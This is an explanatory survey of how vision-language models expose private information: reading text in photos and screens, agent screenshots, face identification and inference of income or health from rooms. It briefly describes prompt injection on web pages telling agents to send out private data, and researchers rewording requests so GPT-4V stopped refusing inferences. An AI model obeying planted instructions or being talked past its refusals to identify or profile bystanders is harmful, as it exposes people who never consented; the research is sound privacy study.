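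By this standard, the plate in the example would be borderline on Anthropic's older models and readable on the newer ones. Real plates are harder to read, and *LP-LLM* (2026) lists motion blur, poor focus, rain, fog and difficult light among the causes. We can therefore use the pixel count to identify plates that are certainly too small to read, but not to predict whether a model will read a larger one correctly.

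Enlarging an image of text can help a model read it, even when this adds no detail. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, rendered passages with characters about 6 pixels tall, then enlarged the same images to 9, 15 and 24 pixels per character, which spread each character over more patches. On questions it could answer from plain text, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the relevant words 49% of the time at 9 pixels and 86% at 15.

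The model did not always use the text it had recognised. At 15 pixels it answered 64% of these questions correctly from the image, but 79% from its own transcript of the image. Models that reason in writing first show little or no such gap, because they copy the relevant words into their reasoning. A tester who asks a question about a letter on a table may therefore get a worse result than one who asks the model to read the letter out. Shi used clean rendered pages, so the exact sizes will not apply to photos.

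Enlarging also helps with photos. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small details in large photos, including everyday scenes and satellite images. Sending each photo as up to nine overlapping tiles plus an overview raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. The Claude models gained even on photos that the service had not shrunk (5 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 12 for Haiku 5.5), which fits Shi's result. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best when it first named the region it needed and then received that region from the original file, which raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 83.0%. Many questions were about an object's colour or position, so these gains are only indirect evidence about reading.

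The best models make few mistakes on larger text. In October 2026 the computer vision company Roboflow gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 95.9% for transcribing whole texts, but only 60.9% for returning a single value. One reason may be that a few wrong characters barely lower a transcription score, while one wrong digit makes a single value wrong, as it would a number plate or house number.

### Filling in letters from knowledge of language

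When a VLM reads a half-legible word, it combines the marks in the image with its knowledge of which words are likely. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine them:

P(word | image) ∝ P(image | word) · P(word)

The first factor on the right measures how well a word fits the marks, and the second measures how likely the word is before the marks are considered. Training rewards a VLM for answers close to those the formula gives, though the model does not work through the formula itself. If a medicine label shows "amoxi", a smudge and "lin", amoxicillin is the only common drug that fits, so the model can correctly infer the smudged letters.

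The same knowledge causes errors when the true text is unusual. Suppose a sign reads "MMOTEL", and the image favours that reading over "MOTEL" by 20 to 1. If "MOTEL" is 1,000 times as common, the formula still favours "MOTEL" by 50 to 1. These odds are invented, but *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models made this error, reading "MOTEL" on a sign edited to say "MMOTEL".

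The team also built a test of 1,730 samples, which includes some ordinary words but focuses on text with little or no meaning, such as lone numbers and incomplete words. GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100, against 96.8 for people. Layers that attended less to the text in the image were more likely to favour the false reading. When the researchers mixed a little of the output of the layer that attended most to the text into the final layer, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8 without further training. In some cases, then, the network evidently had the right reading in an earlier layer and lost it in a later one.

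Knowing a language does little to help a model read a number plate, because most combinations of letters and digits are about equally likely. It cannot expose a mistake either, because a plate with one wrong character looks as plausible as the right one, and it may belong to someone else's car.

Models can also invent text that they cannot read. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on identity cards, receipts and other documents with parts blurred or covered. It scored them on copying the legible characters and leaving gaps for the rest. GPT-4o averaged 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. These scores probably depend on more than reading ability, since GPT-4o did worse on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1), perhaps because it did not follow the unusual answer format. A small model that the researchers trained for the task reached 58.1,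 which suggests that training can reduce this kind of guessing.

A model can do well on ordinary text-recognition benchmarks and still fail on a badly damaged page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of text recognition in historical Uruguayan documents, points out that most test documents are clean and modern. A model can do well on these partly by predicting likely wording.

The models of late 2026 are better at recognising when they cannot read something. In Vohra and Xu's eye exam, no model read any code correctly when the letters were less than half the readable size, and the models rarely claimed falsely to have read one. They made more errors on the photo questions. In cases where a model found the right answer in the tiles but not in the whole photo, the two Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high confidence 43% and 48% of the time, and the two Claude models 5% and 9%.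 The researchers think the multiple-choice format explains much of the difference between the photo questions and the codes, because it always offers a plausible guess.

Both tests gave the model an explicit option to report that the detail was illegible. Users seldom offer that option, so false readings may be more common in everyday use.

### Text that exposes people

The table lists some common kinds of background text and the facts that each can reveal or connect to.

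| Text | What it often shows | What it can be linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate | Registration number | The vehicle's keeper, in official records; other photos of the car |
| Work badge | Name, employer, job | A workplace and a professional profile |
| Envelope or parcel label | Name and address | A home and the people who live there |
| Prescription label | Patient, drug, pharmacy | A likely illness and a neighbourhood |
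| Travel or event ticket | Name, date, place, booking number | A person's future movements; a booking |

These texts differ in how much other information somebody needs to identify the person. Tsaprazlis and colleagues distinguish four levels of private detail. A passport number identifies someone by itself. A full name or a diagnosis needs a little more information, while an occupation or a rough location helps only in combination with several other facts. Belongings and home interiors, at the lowest level, seldom identify anyone. They also cite a finding that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender singles out 87% of people in the United States.

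*MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 VLMs on 36 private attributes, concludes that reasoning contributes more to the privacy risk than perception alone. For example, reading a badge reveals an employee's name, but connecting the badge with a prescription label in another photo links that employee to an illness.

A model that can read private text may still decline to reveal it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VisualLeakBench* with 500 synthetic images of sticky notes containing invented private data. In each test, the user claimed to own the note and asked for help reading it. Claude 4 Sonnet revealed the data in 74.4% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 60.6%, GPT-5.2 in 38.2% and Grok-4 in 20.4%. When Claude revealed the data, it usually added a warning afterwards about sharing it.

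Because the user asked for the text, these figures do not show how often a model volunteers it, for instance when asked only to describe a kitchen. They also combine a model's capability to read the text with its propensity to reveal it. With an added instruction to protect private data, Claude's rate fell to 2.2% on the same pictures, so the drop came from a change in propensity. Grok's low rate may partly reflect poor reading, since the researchers counted answers with missing digits as safe.

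GPT-5.2 read out every date of birth and 86% of the phone numbers, but only 2% of the credit card numbers and 1% of the US social security numbers. It may have learned to withhold certain well-known formats without learning to recognize private information in general. This would be a serious gap, because a date of birth is one of the three facts that together identify most Americans.

Models show a similar pattern when they rate the risk of a picture. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that models often overrated the risk of pictures showing credit cards, and sometimes of pictures showing objects that only looked like credit cards. When told to assume that all faces were anonymous, Gemini 3 Flash often gave medical scenes a risk score near zero.

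### Screens in photos and reflections

Developers deliberately train VLMs to read screens, but this has the unplanned effect of exposing bystanders, because screens often show the names and messages of people other than the user.

A photo of a desk captures whatever the monitor shows at that moment. Suppose a laptop screen 1,920 pixels wide fills a quarter of the width of a 4,032-pixel photo. The photo records the screen at 1,008 pixels wide, about half the screen's own resolution. Capital letters 11 pixels tall on the screen, a normal size for a web page, are then just under 6 pixels tall in the photo. Scaling for Anthropic's newer models cuts this to about 3 pixels, at or below the limit of legibility. Headings and the names at the top of a chat are usually larger and may stay legible. In a crop from the original photo, the body text becomes borderline legible too.

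Anyone who shares a photo also shares any screen visible in it, whether the photo goes to a group chat, a social network or an AI company's servers, and each recipient keeps it under its own rules. A colleague whose email is open on a monitor in the background usually does not know the photo exists.

Researchers knew long before general VLMs existed that reflections can expose a screen outside the picture. Early experiments used a telescope more than 30 metres away to recover a screen's contents from its reflection in teapots, glasses and eyeballs, according to *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026). Later researchers used ordinary cameras and reflections in sunglasses to recover what people typed on their phones.

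On a video call, an attacker no longer needs to be nearby, because the victim's webcam sends the reflection to everyone in the meeting. In *Private Eye*, Long and colleagues studied the physical limits of recovering text from reflections in glasses during such calls. *EyeQ* (2026), a study of reflections in the eye, notes that reflections in glasses have also revealed which websites a person visits during a call.

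Reading a screen from its reflection in glasses has limits, since many people do not wear glasses and a reflection may come from a window instead of a screen. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* therefore aims to infer what a person is doing on a screen from the light it casts on their face. This light scatters much more than a reflection in glasses, which makes the screen's contents harder to recognise.

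These studies show that the information can reach a camera, but they are weak evidence of how much of it a general VLM can recover. Most of the earlier studies used purpose-built methods. In the geolocation tests by Luo and colleagues, general models did worst on photos whose clues appeared only in reflections. A reflection on a curved surface is small, distorted and often faint, so a VLM is also likely to guess.

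### Screenshots taken by agents

An agent that operates a computer needs to see the screen all the time. Operator, an agent that OpenAI (2025) moved to its o3 model in May 2025, looks at web pages in its own browser and then types, clicks and scrolls. Each screenshot includes everything visible on the page, whether or not the task requires it. If a user asks an agent to find a flight confirmation in an inbox, the screenshot may also show the opening words of a friend's message about her divorce, which she never chose to send to an AI company.

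Screenshots can reach more than one system. In Operator, a separate monitor also checks the current screenshot for signs of an attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a later agent that works in a remote browser, so it views the inbox on a machine the user does not control. This agent can also connect to services such as Google Drive.

A developer's program that uses Anthropic's models resends the whole conversation with each request, normally including earlier screenshots. A friend's message that appears on screen for a second at the third step of a task may therefore still be part of the model's input at the thirtieth. In its guide for developers, Anthropic says it does not train models on uploaded images. Developers can delete images they stored through its separate file service, but not those sent directly in a request, which Anthropic keeps for a period set by its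 retention policy.

Anthropic also treats screenshots from its computer-use tool differently from other images. It rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them, so the developer's program has to scale them first, which determines how much small text stays legible. Developers have good reason to keep text legible, because an agent has to read a button to press the right one. The resolution needed for that also makes the messages beside the button readable.

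OpenAI has tested whether its agents reveal private data by mistake, for example by typing it into an online form. For the o3 version of Operator, it reviewed nine scenarios by hand and judged the remaining risk to be low. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of its manual tests, but eight passes rule out only failure rates above about 31% (at 95% confidence).

Attacks are harder for an agent to withstand. For example, a web page can contain instructions to send out private data. When OpenAI tested this with data already in the conversation, the model behind ChatGPT agent resisted in 78% of cases, compared with 80% for the o3 version of Operator. When the agent had to fetch the data first, the figures were 67% and 75%. OpenAI tested only the model. The full product has further defences, such as monitors and a mode that pauses the agent on sensitive pages when the user is not watching.

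OpenAI describes an agent's mistakes as a risk to the user's own data. Its tests provide little evidence about bystanders' privacy, since an agent can pass all of them and still read a friend's message each time it opens the user's inbox.

Wang and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring this, with 25 real images that included emails, chats and forms. The four models disclosed the private data in 16 to 50% of cases when asked to read the images. The sample is small, and the user again asked for the text, but the findings suggest that the sticky-note results are not just a product of artificial pictures.

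### Continuous capture

Recall, a feature Microsoft announced in May 2024 for a new class of Windows PCs, saves a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the contents searchable, so a user can find a page or message again from a vague description. Security researchers criticised the first version because other programs on the PC could easily read the stored text. Microsoft postponed the release to 2025, made the feature optional and encrypted the archive. It says the pictures stay on the user's PC.

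Storing Recall's screenshots locally keeps them off a company's servers, but it does not protect the people who write to the user. They had no say in whether Recall was switched on, and messages they set to disappear can remain in the screenshots. For this reason, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its window on Windows in May 2025.

Microsoft also added a filter that tries to leave out passwords, card numbers and similar data, which often have a recognisable format. A filter of this kind will usually miss private information that has no set format, like a friend's account of an illness.

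In workplace monitoring, the employer decides what to record. Some monitoring programs take screenshots of employees' computers at intervals and upload them to an account the employer controls, often on the software vendor's servers. The screenshots can include employees' private messages and the words of customers and patients who have no relationship with the vendor.

Screen captures are much easier to read than photos of a screen because they copy the pixels exactly. A capture 1,920 pixels wide reaches Anthropic's newer models at full size. On the older models it shrinks to 1,456 pixels, which reduces capital letters from 11 pixels to about 8. That is still well above the smallest readable sizes in the eye exam.

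Reading the captures with a VLM is also cheap. One screenshot per minute over an eight-hour day makes 480 images. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses 1,560 tokens for each, so reading a day's images costs about 75 cents at Anthropic's prices, plus the cost of the written output. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each image would need 80 minutes. Employers could previously collect far more screenshots than anyone had time to look at, but a VLM can read them all.

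Automatic reading in the workplace also risks errors. If a model misreads a name or figure in a screenshot of an employee's screen and includes it in a report to a manager, the employee may never see the screenshot that would show the mistake.

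## Naming people from faces and surroundings

A photo can reveal a person's name even when it contains no legible text, such as a name on a badge or parcel label. A VLM may name someone whose face often appeared with their name in its training data, which applies mostly to public figures. A face-search engine, which is a separate kind of system, may match the face to a picture in its database, so anyone in that database can be identified. The surroundings may also leave only one candidate, such as the one woman on a committee whose meeting the photo shows. Anyone who has left enough traces online can be identified this way.

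### Recalling a face from training

A VLM can name a person from their face because training has adjusted its network so that the face makes a certain name more likely in the answer. It does not search stored photos. If training never linked the face to a name, the model may reply that it cannot identify the person, or it may give the name of somebody similar.

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) measured how many pictures it takes to create such a link. They trained 18 versions of CLIP on 2.8 million captioned images, to which they had added between 1 and 75 captioned pictures of each of 100 actors. Another 100 actors were absent from the training data. They then gave each model up to 30 photos of an actor and a list of 1,000 names to choose from, and repeated this with 21 different phrasings. For each phrasing i, they took the name zᵢ that the model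 chose most often. The score was the number of phrasings that produced the right name:

S = Σᵢ 1[zᵢ = true name]

The researchers concluded that an actor was in the training data if S was at least 1. This test found more than 95% of the actors who were in the data when each had 75 training pictures, and about two thirds when each had 10. With a single picture per actor, it still found 24.9% for one version of CLIP. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the actors who were not in the data.

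The result for a single picture probably overstates the risk from today's much larger training sets, in which one picture is a far smaller share of the data. In a CLIP model trained on 400 million images, the test detected about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times. The test was also easier than identifying a stranger from a snapshot. It used up to 30 photos, required only one of 21 phrasings to succeed, and always included the right name in a list of candidates, which someone with a snapshot usually doesn't have. Hintersdorf and colleagues used only well-known actors, to respect the privacy of others, so any conclusion about private people is an extrapolation. But a person does not have to be very famous to end up in such data. The team picked 18 European actors they expected to be missing from the 400 million images and found 10 of them there.

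In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) measured how recognition depends on fame. They tested CLIP on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 web photos of 5,749 people. They used the number of photos of each person in the collection as a rough measure of how often that person appears online.

| Photos of the person in the collection | CLIP chose the right name |
|---|---|
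| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% |

A person with one photo in this collection may have thousands elsewhere on the web, so the left column does not show how many training images there were of each person. The trend is still clear, and it is what one would expect of a skill learned from captions.

A model that names celebrities can also mistake strangers for them. On photos of 500 celebrities, CLIP chose the right name 88.7% of the time when everyone was on the list. Rubab and colleagues then left half of the test celebrities off the list, so the right response to their photos was to name nobody. When wrong names were limited to 1% of those photos, CLIP named only 55.5% of the people who were on the list. Allowing wrong names for 10% of the photos raised this to 83.7%. Most people are not on any list of celebrities, so a model that always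 answers will name many of them wrongly.

### Fame is local, and models differ

Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, asked open VLMs to name people without giving them a list of options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of them on faces, named 92.9% of the international celebrities but only 17.2% of the German ones, who included the footballer Toni Kroos and the politician Markus Söder. Asking in German made almost no difference, so the problem lay in recognising the faces. The gap was much smaller for sights, where the same model named 88.9% of the German ones and 96.8% of the international ones. A model probably needs more pictures to learn a face than a building, because a face changes more with age, angle and expression.

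Model size does not reliably predict this skill. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 percentage points lower than an 8-billion-parameter one on 340 questions about celebrities. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that InternVL3.5, a family of open Chinese models, could not name most celebrities at all. The 14-billion-parameter version recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photos of each. It never recognised the footballer Lionel Messi, and in two of his photos it named his rival Cristiano Ronaldo instead. It misidentified a singer from the Korean band BTS as four other Korean men. These errors suggest that the model had learned a general type of face and answered with a well-known name that fit the type.

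Image generators can also produce a well-known person's face from their name. Many generators rely on CLIP or a similar model to interpret text, and Hintersdorf and colleagues warn that a name alone could be enough to produce a defamatory picture. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tests whether an image generator produces the real face or invents one, using 1,269 names from Wikipedia that range from world-famous to obscure. It measures fame by page views.

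### Searching a database of faces

A face-search engine's operator first collects pictures, usually from the web. Software finds the faces in them, and a neural network converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it (512 numbers in the networks Rubab and colleagues tested). The engine stores each template with the address of the page the picture came from. When a user submits a photo, the network makes a template of the face in it, and the engine returns the pages whose stored templates are most similar.

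This network learns to give similar templates to photos of the same person and dissimilar ones to photos of different people, so it can match people who never appeared in its training data. It doesn't need names, because the user gets the name from the page where the matching photo appears. One picture in the database is enough, even if somebody else took it and the person is only in the background.

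The two best-known face search engines differ mainly in who may use them. PimEyes is a website open to the public. Clearview AI has collected billions of pictures and sells searches to the police, among others. Hintersdorf and colleagues report that Clearview broke data protection law in Canada, Australia and parts of Europe.

General VLMs are much worse at comparing faces than such specialised networks. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave open VLMs pairs of photos and asked whether both showed the same person. Guessing would score 50%. The best VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% over six photo collections, while a specialised network averaged 97.3%. The gap was widest for photos taken up to 30 years apart, where the VLM scored 66.0% and the specialised network 98.3%. These scores are a poor guide to the best models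 of late 2026, because the collections' licences did not allow tests of commercial models and all the VLMs date from 2025 or earlier.

Even a small error rate matters when the database is large. If an engine wrongly matches two different people with probability f, a search through N faces produces on average

E = N · f

wrong matches. With an error rate of one in a million, a search through a billion faces would return about 1,000 strangers along with the right person. An engine can show only the closest matches, but the closest match may still be a stranger if the right person is not in the database. The best VLM in this test was wrong about one pair in fifteen even on its easiest collection, which probably makes it useless for searching more than a handful of faces. It would also have to process images for every comparison, while comparing two templates takes a fraction of a millisecond.

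### Errors across demographic groups

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also compared accuracy on a collection that sorts faces into four groups, with 6,000 pairs for each.

| Model | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (VLM) | 60.4% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| InternVL3-8B (VLM) | 64.4% | 63.1% | 66.4% | 64.0% |
| Specialised, trained on celebrity photos | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
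| Specialised, trained on synthetic faces | 88.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |

Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 40% of the pairs of African faces and 23% of the pairs of Caucasian faces. Guessing would get half right, so the model was not much better than chance on African faces. InternVL3-8B had a smaller gap, largely because it did poorly on every group.

The specialised network trained on celebrity photos made 2.5 times as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones, and 3.4 times as many on Asian faces, although only 1.6 points separated its best and worst groups. In a search through millions of faces, a ratio like this could mean several times as many false matches for one group as for another. The true gaps may differ from these figures because the network's training photos and the test photos both come from a collection called MS-Celeb.

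The network trained on synthetic faces did best on the African group and worst on the Indian one, so the order of the groups depends at least partly on the training data, not just on how hard their faces are to tell apart. These tests only involve comparing two faces. The gaps may be larger when a VLM recalls names, because they then also depend on whose captioned pictures are on the web, as the German celebrities show.

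### Stored templates can lead to names

Companies that use face recognition often delete the photos and keep only the templates, which look like meaningless lists of numbers. Matching a template to a person normally requires a database of known faces, but Rubab and colleagues identified well-known people without one. They used pictures of 350 people to fit a linear formula that converts a specialised network's templates into CLIP's vectors, then tested it on 150 others. Using only the converted template, CLIP matched it to the right name out of 500 in 63.0% of cases for the best network and about 17% for two older designs.

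The templates in the experiment describe little besides the face, so CLIP must have linked many of these names to the faces themselves and not just to stages, podiums or football shirts. The method adds no knowledge about anyone, so it cannot name a private person whom CLIP does not know. Rubab and colleagues recommend that companies alter stored templates so that they still match each other but can no longer be converted into the vectors of public models.

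### Working out a name from the surroundings

People can also be identified from details in a photo other than their faces. Someone can look up a runner's race number in the results, or use a uniform and the ward sign behind it to find a hospital's staff page. Companions can also help identify a person. If a photo shows a minister arm in arm with an unknown man at a wedding, a newspaper report on the wedding may name the man.

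Each clue reduces the number of people who could be in the picture. If a fraction pᵢ of a group fits clue i and the clues are independent, the number of people left out of N is about

n = N · p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees. If one in 30 works at the office in the photo, one in 10 of those belongs to the team named on the whiteboard, and one in 10 of that team has red hair, about one employee fits all three clues. Real clues overlap, so they usually narrow the group less than this. For example, a nurse's uniform makes it more likely that the person is a woman, so seeing that the person is a woman adds little.

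Somebody still has to find the list with the names, and AI agents have become much better at this. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested agents with web search on anonymised synthetic interviews based on real people. It describes the improvement from GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, to GPT-5.6-Terra, released in July 2026, as a qualitative shift. It also concludes that removing names offers little protection and that a defence has to break up identifying combinations of facts. The test covered only people who had published the same facts about themselves online. It also used text, so it is indirect evidence about photos, but once a VLM has turned a photo into a list of clues, the rest of the search is much the same.

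Surroundings can also mislead, since a fan may wear a Messi shirt and the man next to the minister may be a bodyguard. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mandela-Bench* that a familiar scene can override a face. They replaced the public figure's face with a synthetic one in 132 famous photographs. When asked only who was in the picture, six of 36 models named the original person in at least half of the cases, and the worst did so in 72.7%.

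Failure to tell the faces apart explains only part of this. When shown the faces alone, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 distinguished the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. When shown the full photographs from those 55 cases, it still judged 63.6% of them authentic. It evidently named the person from its memory of the photograph. A high score on well-known pictures of celebrities is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises faces, and new photos with plain backgrounds would be a better test.

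### Joining a general model to a face-search engine

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system called I-XRAY. The camera in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses captured the faces of passers-by, and PimEyes found web pages with matching pictures. A language model extracted a name from those pages, and the program used it to look up details such as a home address in online directories. In their video, the students used the results to strike up conversations with strangers as if they had met before. They did not release the program, and they published advice on removing personal data from such services.

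All the parts already existed, and the language model did not recognise anybody. It replaced the person who would otherwise have looked through the search results, opened the pages and worked out which name belonged to the picture. Doing this by hand took some patience and several minutes per face, but the system did it while the wearer was still standing in front of the stranger. The video shows only successes, so it gives no error rate.

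For people in photos, the main effect of face-search engines is that a model can name more of them. On its own, a model can name few people who are not well known, but with a face-search engine it can name anyone whose picture is on a page that also gives a name. Training a model to forget faces, or training it on fewer of them, would not prevent this.

Combining face matching with clues from the surroundings can make errors both rarer and more harmful. If the surroundings show that somebody works at a company with 200 employees, only 200 faces are left to compare. At an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of wrong matches is 1,000 when searching a billion faces, but 0.0002 when searching 200. An automated system that doesn't use the surroundings to narrow the search may take the first match and write a fluent profile of the wrong person, including an address. A person looking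 at a page of similar faces can see that there are several candidates.

Someone who knows a person's name can also look up other information about them. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for a wider view of AI privacy risks, warns that models with web search let people without technical skills gather scattered details about somebody, including pets' names, which are often answers to security questions. Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, has built a language model into its search to retrieve and summarise users' posts.

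### Face recognition in consumer glasses

By 2026 Meta itself had built much of a similar system. In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed an unreleased feature called NameTag in the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The code was designed to identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer when it recognised someone. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core parts as early as January but had apparently not switched the feature on.

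NameTag worked like a face-search engine and did not rely on a VLM's memory. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) explains that NameTag turned each face into a biometric signature and compared that signature with profiles stored on the phone. Its reach would have depended on whose profiles Meta stored. Profiles of the wearer's friends would help somebody who forgets names, but profiles of every Facebook user would let the wearer identify most people on a city street. In both cases the system would have to scan strangers' faces to check for a match, and it would not tell them they had been scanned.

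Meta removed the code one day after the report. *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the feature purely exploratory and said that Meta had made no final decision. The removal is weak evidence that Meta has given up the idea, since a company can restore code in any app update. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published patent for a system that would identify people by their faces and make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. The patent is also weak evidence of Meta's plans, since companies patent many things that they never sell.

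The risk also extends beyond official features, because I-XRAY needed only a camera from the glasses. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne notes that some people physically disable it.

European data protection law puts biometric data in a special category, as Tsaprazlis and colleagues point out, and regulators there have acted against Clearview AI. SmarterArticles' headline claim that no law protects bystanders is therefore too strong for Europe. But the law largely exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, so it protects bystanders less from a private person wearing glasses than from a company that builds a database.

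### OpenAI's distinction after three years

In July 2023, before OpenAI released image input widely, its policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told The New York Times that GPT-4V could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. She said it did not work as comprehensively as face recognition tools like Clearview AI and PimEyes.

The technical part of this distinction still holds for a model without tools. A VLM recalls faces from training, while a face-search engine looks them up in a database, where adding a person takes seconds. But having a Wikipedia page is a poor guide to whether a VLM can recognize someone. Toni Kroos and Markus Söder have long had pages, but the best open model in Peinl and Tischler's test missed more than four out of five German celebrities. A model may also recognize someone without a page, since Hintersdorf and colleagues found that CLIP could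 learn a face from a few captioned pictures.

OpenAI tested GPT-4V on less prominent people, using photos of its own employees. But it measured the published scores after refusal training, so they do not show whether the model could recognize any of these faces. Users were interested in identifying people. In OpenAI's sample of requests from early users, 20% fell into a group whose typical questions included "who is this?"

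Web search has weakened the distinction considerably. Image search can find the same picture on a page that names the people in it, so the model can name a private person without comparing any faces. *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (2026) describes an agent that runs an image search, picks out relevant elements such as faces, logos or places from the results, and decides whether to continue with a text search. If no copy of the picture is online, the agent can still search for the event or workplace shown in the picture.

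How easily a VLM with ordinary web search can name a private person depends on the photo. A new picture of the person against a white wall provides very few clues, although a face-search engine could still find a match. If the same person is standing at a conference stall under the name of a small firm, the model may be able to identify them from the firm's website alone.

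## Inferring private facts about people from their photos

A photo can reveal private facts about a person, such as income or health, without revealing their name. Deducing such facts from indirect clues is called attribute inference, and it works even when nobody is in the picture. For example, a VLM may guess the age, sex, job and salary of someone who posts a photo of their empty living room to ask where the sofa should go.

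### From objects to facts about their owner

A VLM links the objects in a room to what it has learned from text about the people who own such things. Most of these links are weak, because the same object can be in a room for several reasons.

| Fact | Possible clue | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Single bed and school trophies | Parents left the room unchanged |
| Sex | Clothes over a chair | They belong to a partner |
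| Income | Large television, new appliances | The flat came furnished |
| Occupation | Stethoscope on a desk | The owner is still a student |
| Relationship | Two toothbrushes | The owner has a flatmate |
| Health | Walking frame in the hall | A parent is visiting |

Habits can serve as clues too, for example if someone posts a picture from the same gym every morning.

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which clues models use to infer personal details from 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They obscured one kind of object at a time and repeated the inference. Obscuring the people lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for occupation, 6 for age and 5 for gender. It had no significant effect on accuracy for education, marital status or income, so the clues to these evidently came from the surroundings. Blurring faces therefore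 does little to hide a person's income. Obscuring televisions lowered accuracy on income by 5 points.

### The first systematic test

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, chose images, mostly without people, from discussion groups on Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms. The researchers labelled every image themselves to protect the owners' privacy. While labelling, they could search the web but not look at the rest of the owner's profile, and they recorded only facts they thought they could reliably infer. They then read the owner's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, 169 of them about location.

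GPT-4V got 77.6% of the labels right, or about 75% excluding the location labels. The table shows its results for the other attributes, along with the results for CogAgent-VQA, the best freely available model in the test, and Google's Gemini-Pro.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
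| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Has a partner | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

Some of these scores are based on very few cases. GPT-4V's 69.2% for partners is 18 right answers out of 26, where coin flips would average 13. Gemini-Pro's scores are low partly because it often replied that it could not tell an owner's sex from a picture with no person in it.

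The labels cover only facts that a careful person could work out from the image, so the 77.6% figure doesn't measure how many ordinary photos reveal such facts. Also, if the researchers and the model shared a stereotype, for example about a tidy pink bedroom, the model's guess counted as correct unless the owner's comments happened to contradict it.

When asked directly, GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the questions and answered 20.6% correctly. After the researchers reworded the request, it refused 1.2% and answered 76.0% correctly. Refusals explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4V was right on fewer than half of the questions it did not refuse the first time.

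Accuracy rose with general capability across the seven models, whose ranking closely matched their ranking on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. Tömekçe and colleagues concluded that stronger models would bring a greater risk to privacy, and that training a model to infer less might make it less useful. Inferring private facts from photos was already cheap in 2024. GPT-4V processed the images in five minutes for $12, while the researchers spent about 40 hours, worth some $1,400, labelling them.

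### What later models can do

Later tests broadly confirm that the capability has grown, at least for tasks that depend on connecting clues. *MultiPriv* gave models scattered images and documents about 40 synthetic people and asked them to work out which details belonged to the same person and what could be inferred from them. GPT-5 refused 45% of these tasks and answered 91% of the rest correctly. Small models also did well, with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scoring 87.1%, almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter version. The synthetic profiles contain explicit links such as names and faces, which probably makes the task easier than estimating someone's salary from a photo of their sofa.

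Models still have difficulty inferring a person's income from a picture unless it is shown explicitly. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), adding images to a person's text raised the models' average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9, but income was the hardest attribute for every model. *PriMobiBench* (2026) used phone screens, which often display such facts, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.82 to 0.88 out of 1 on explicit financial details, including income level. On health, it scored 0.73 to 0.90 when the screen showed clear visual cues and 0.20 to 0.54 when the cues were more subtle.

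Zhang and colleagues describe the models' inferences from videos as superhuman, but that claim depends heavily on how one counts unanswered questions. GPT-4o-mini was right about the creator's occupation 76.9% of the time when it answered, but it answered in only 3.5% of cases, so it was right in less than 3% of all cases. The human participants always answered and were right 29.9% of the time. Qwen-VL-Plus, which seldom declined to answer, was right in about 32% of all cases, only slightly more often than people.

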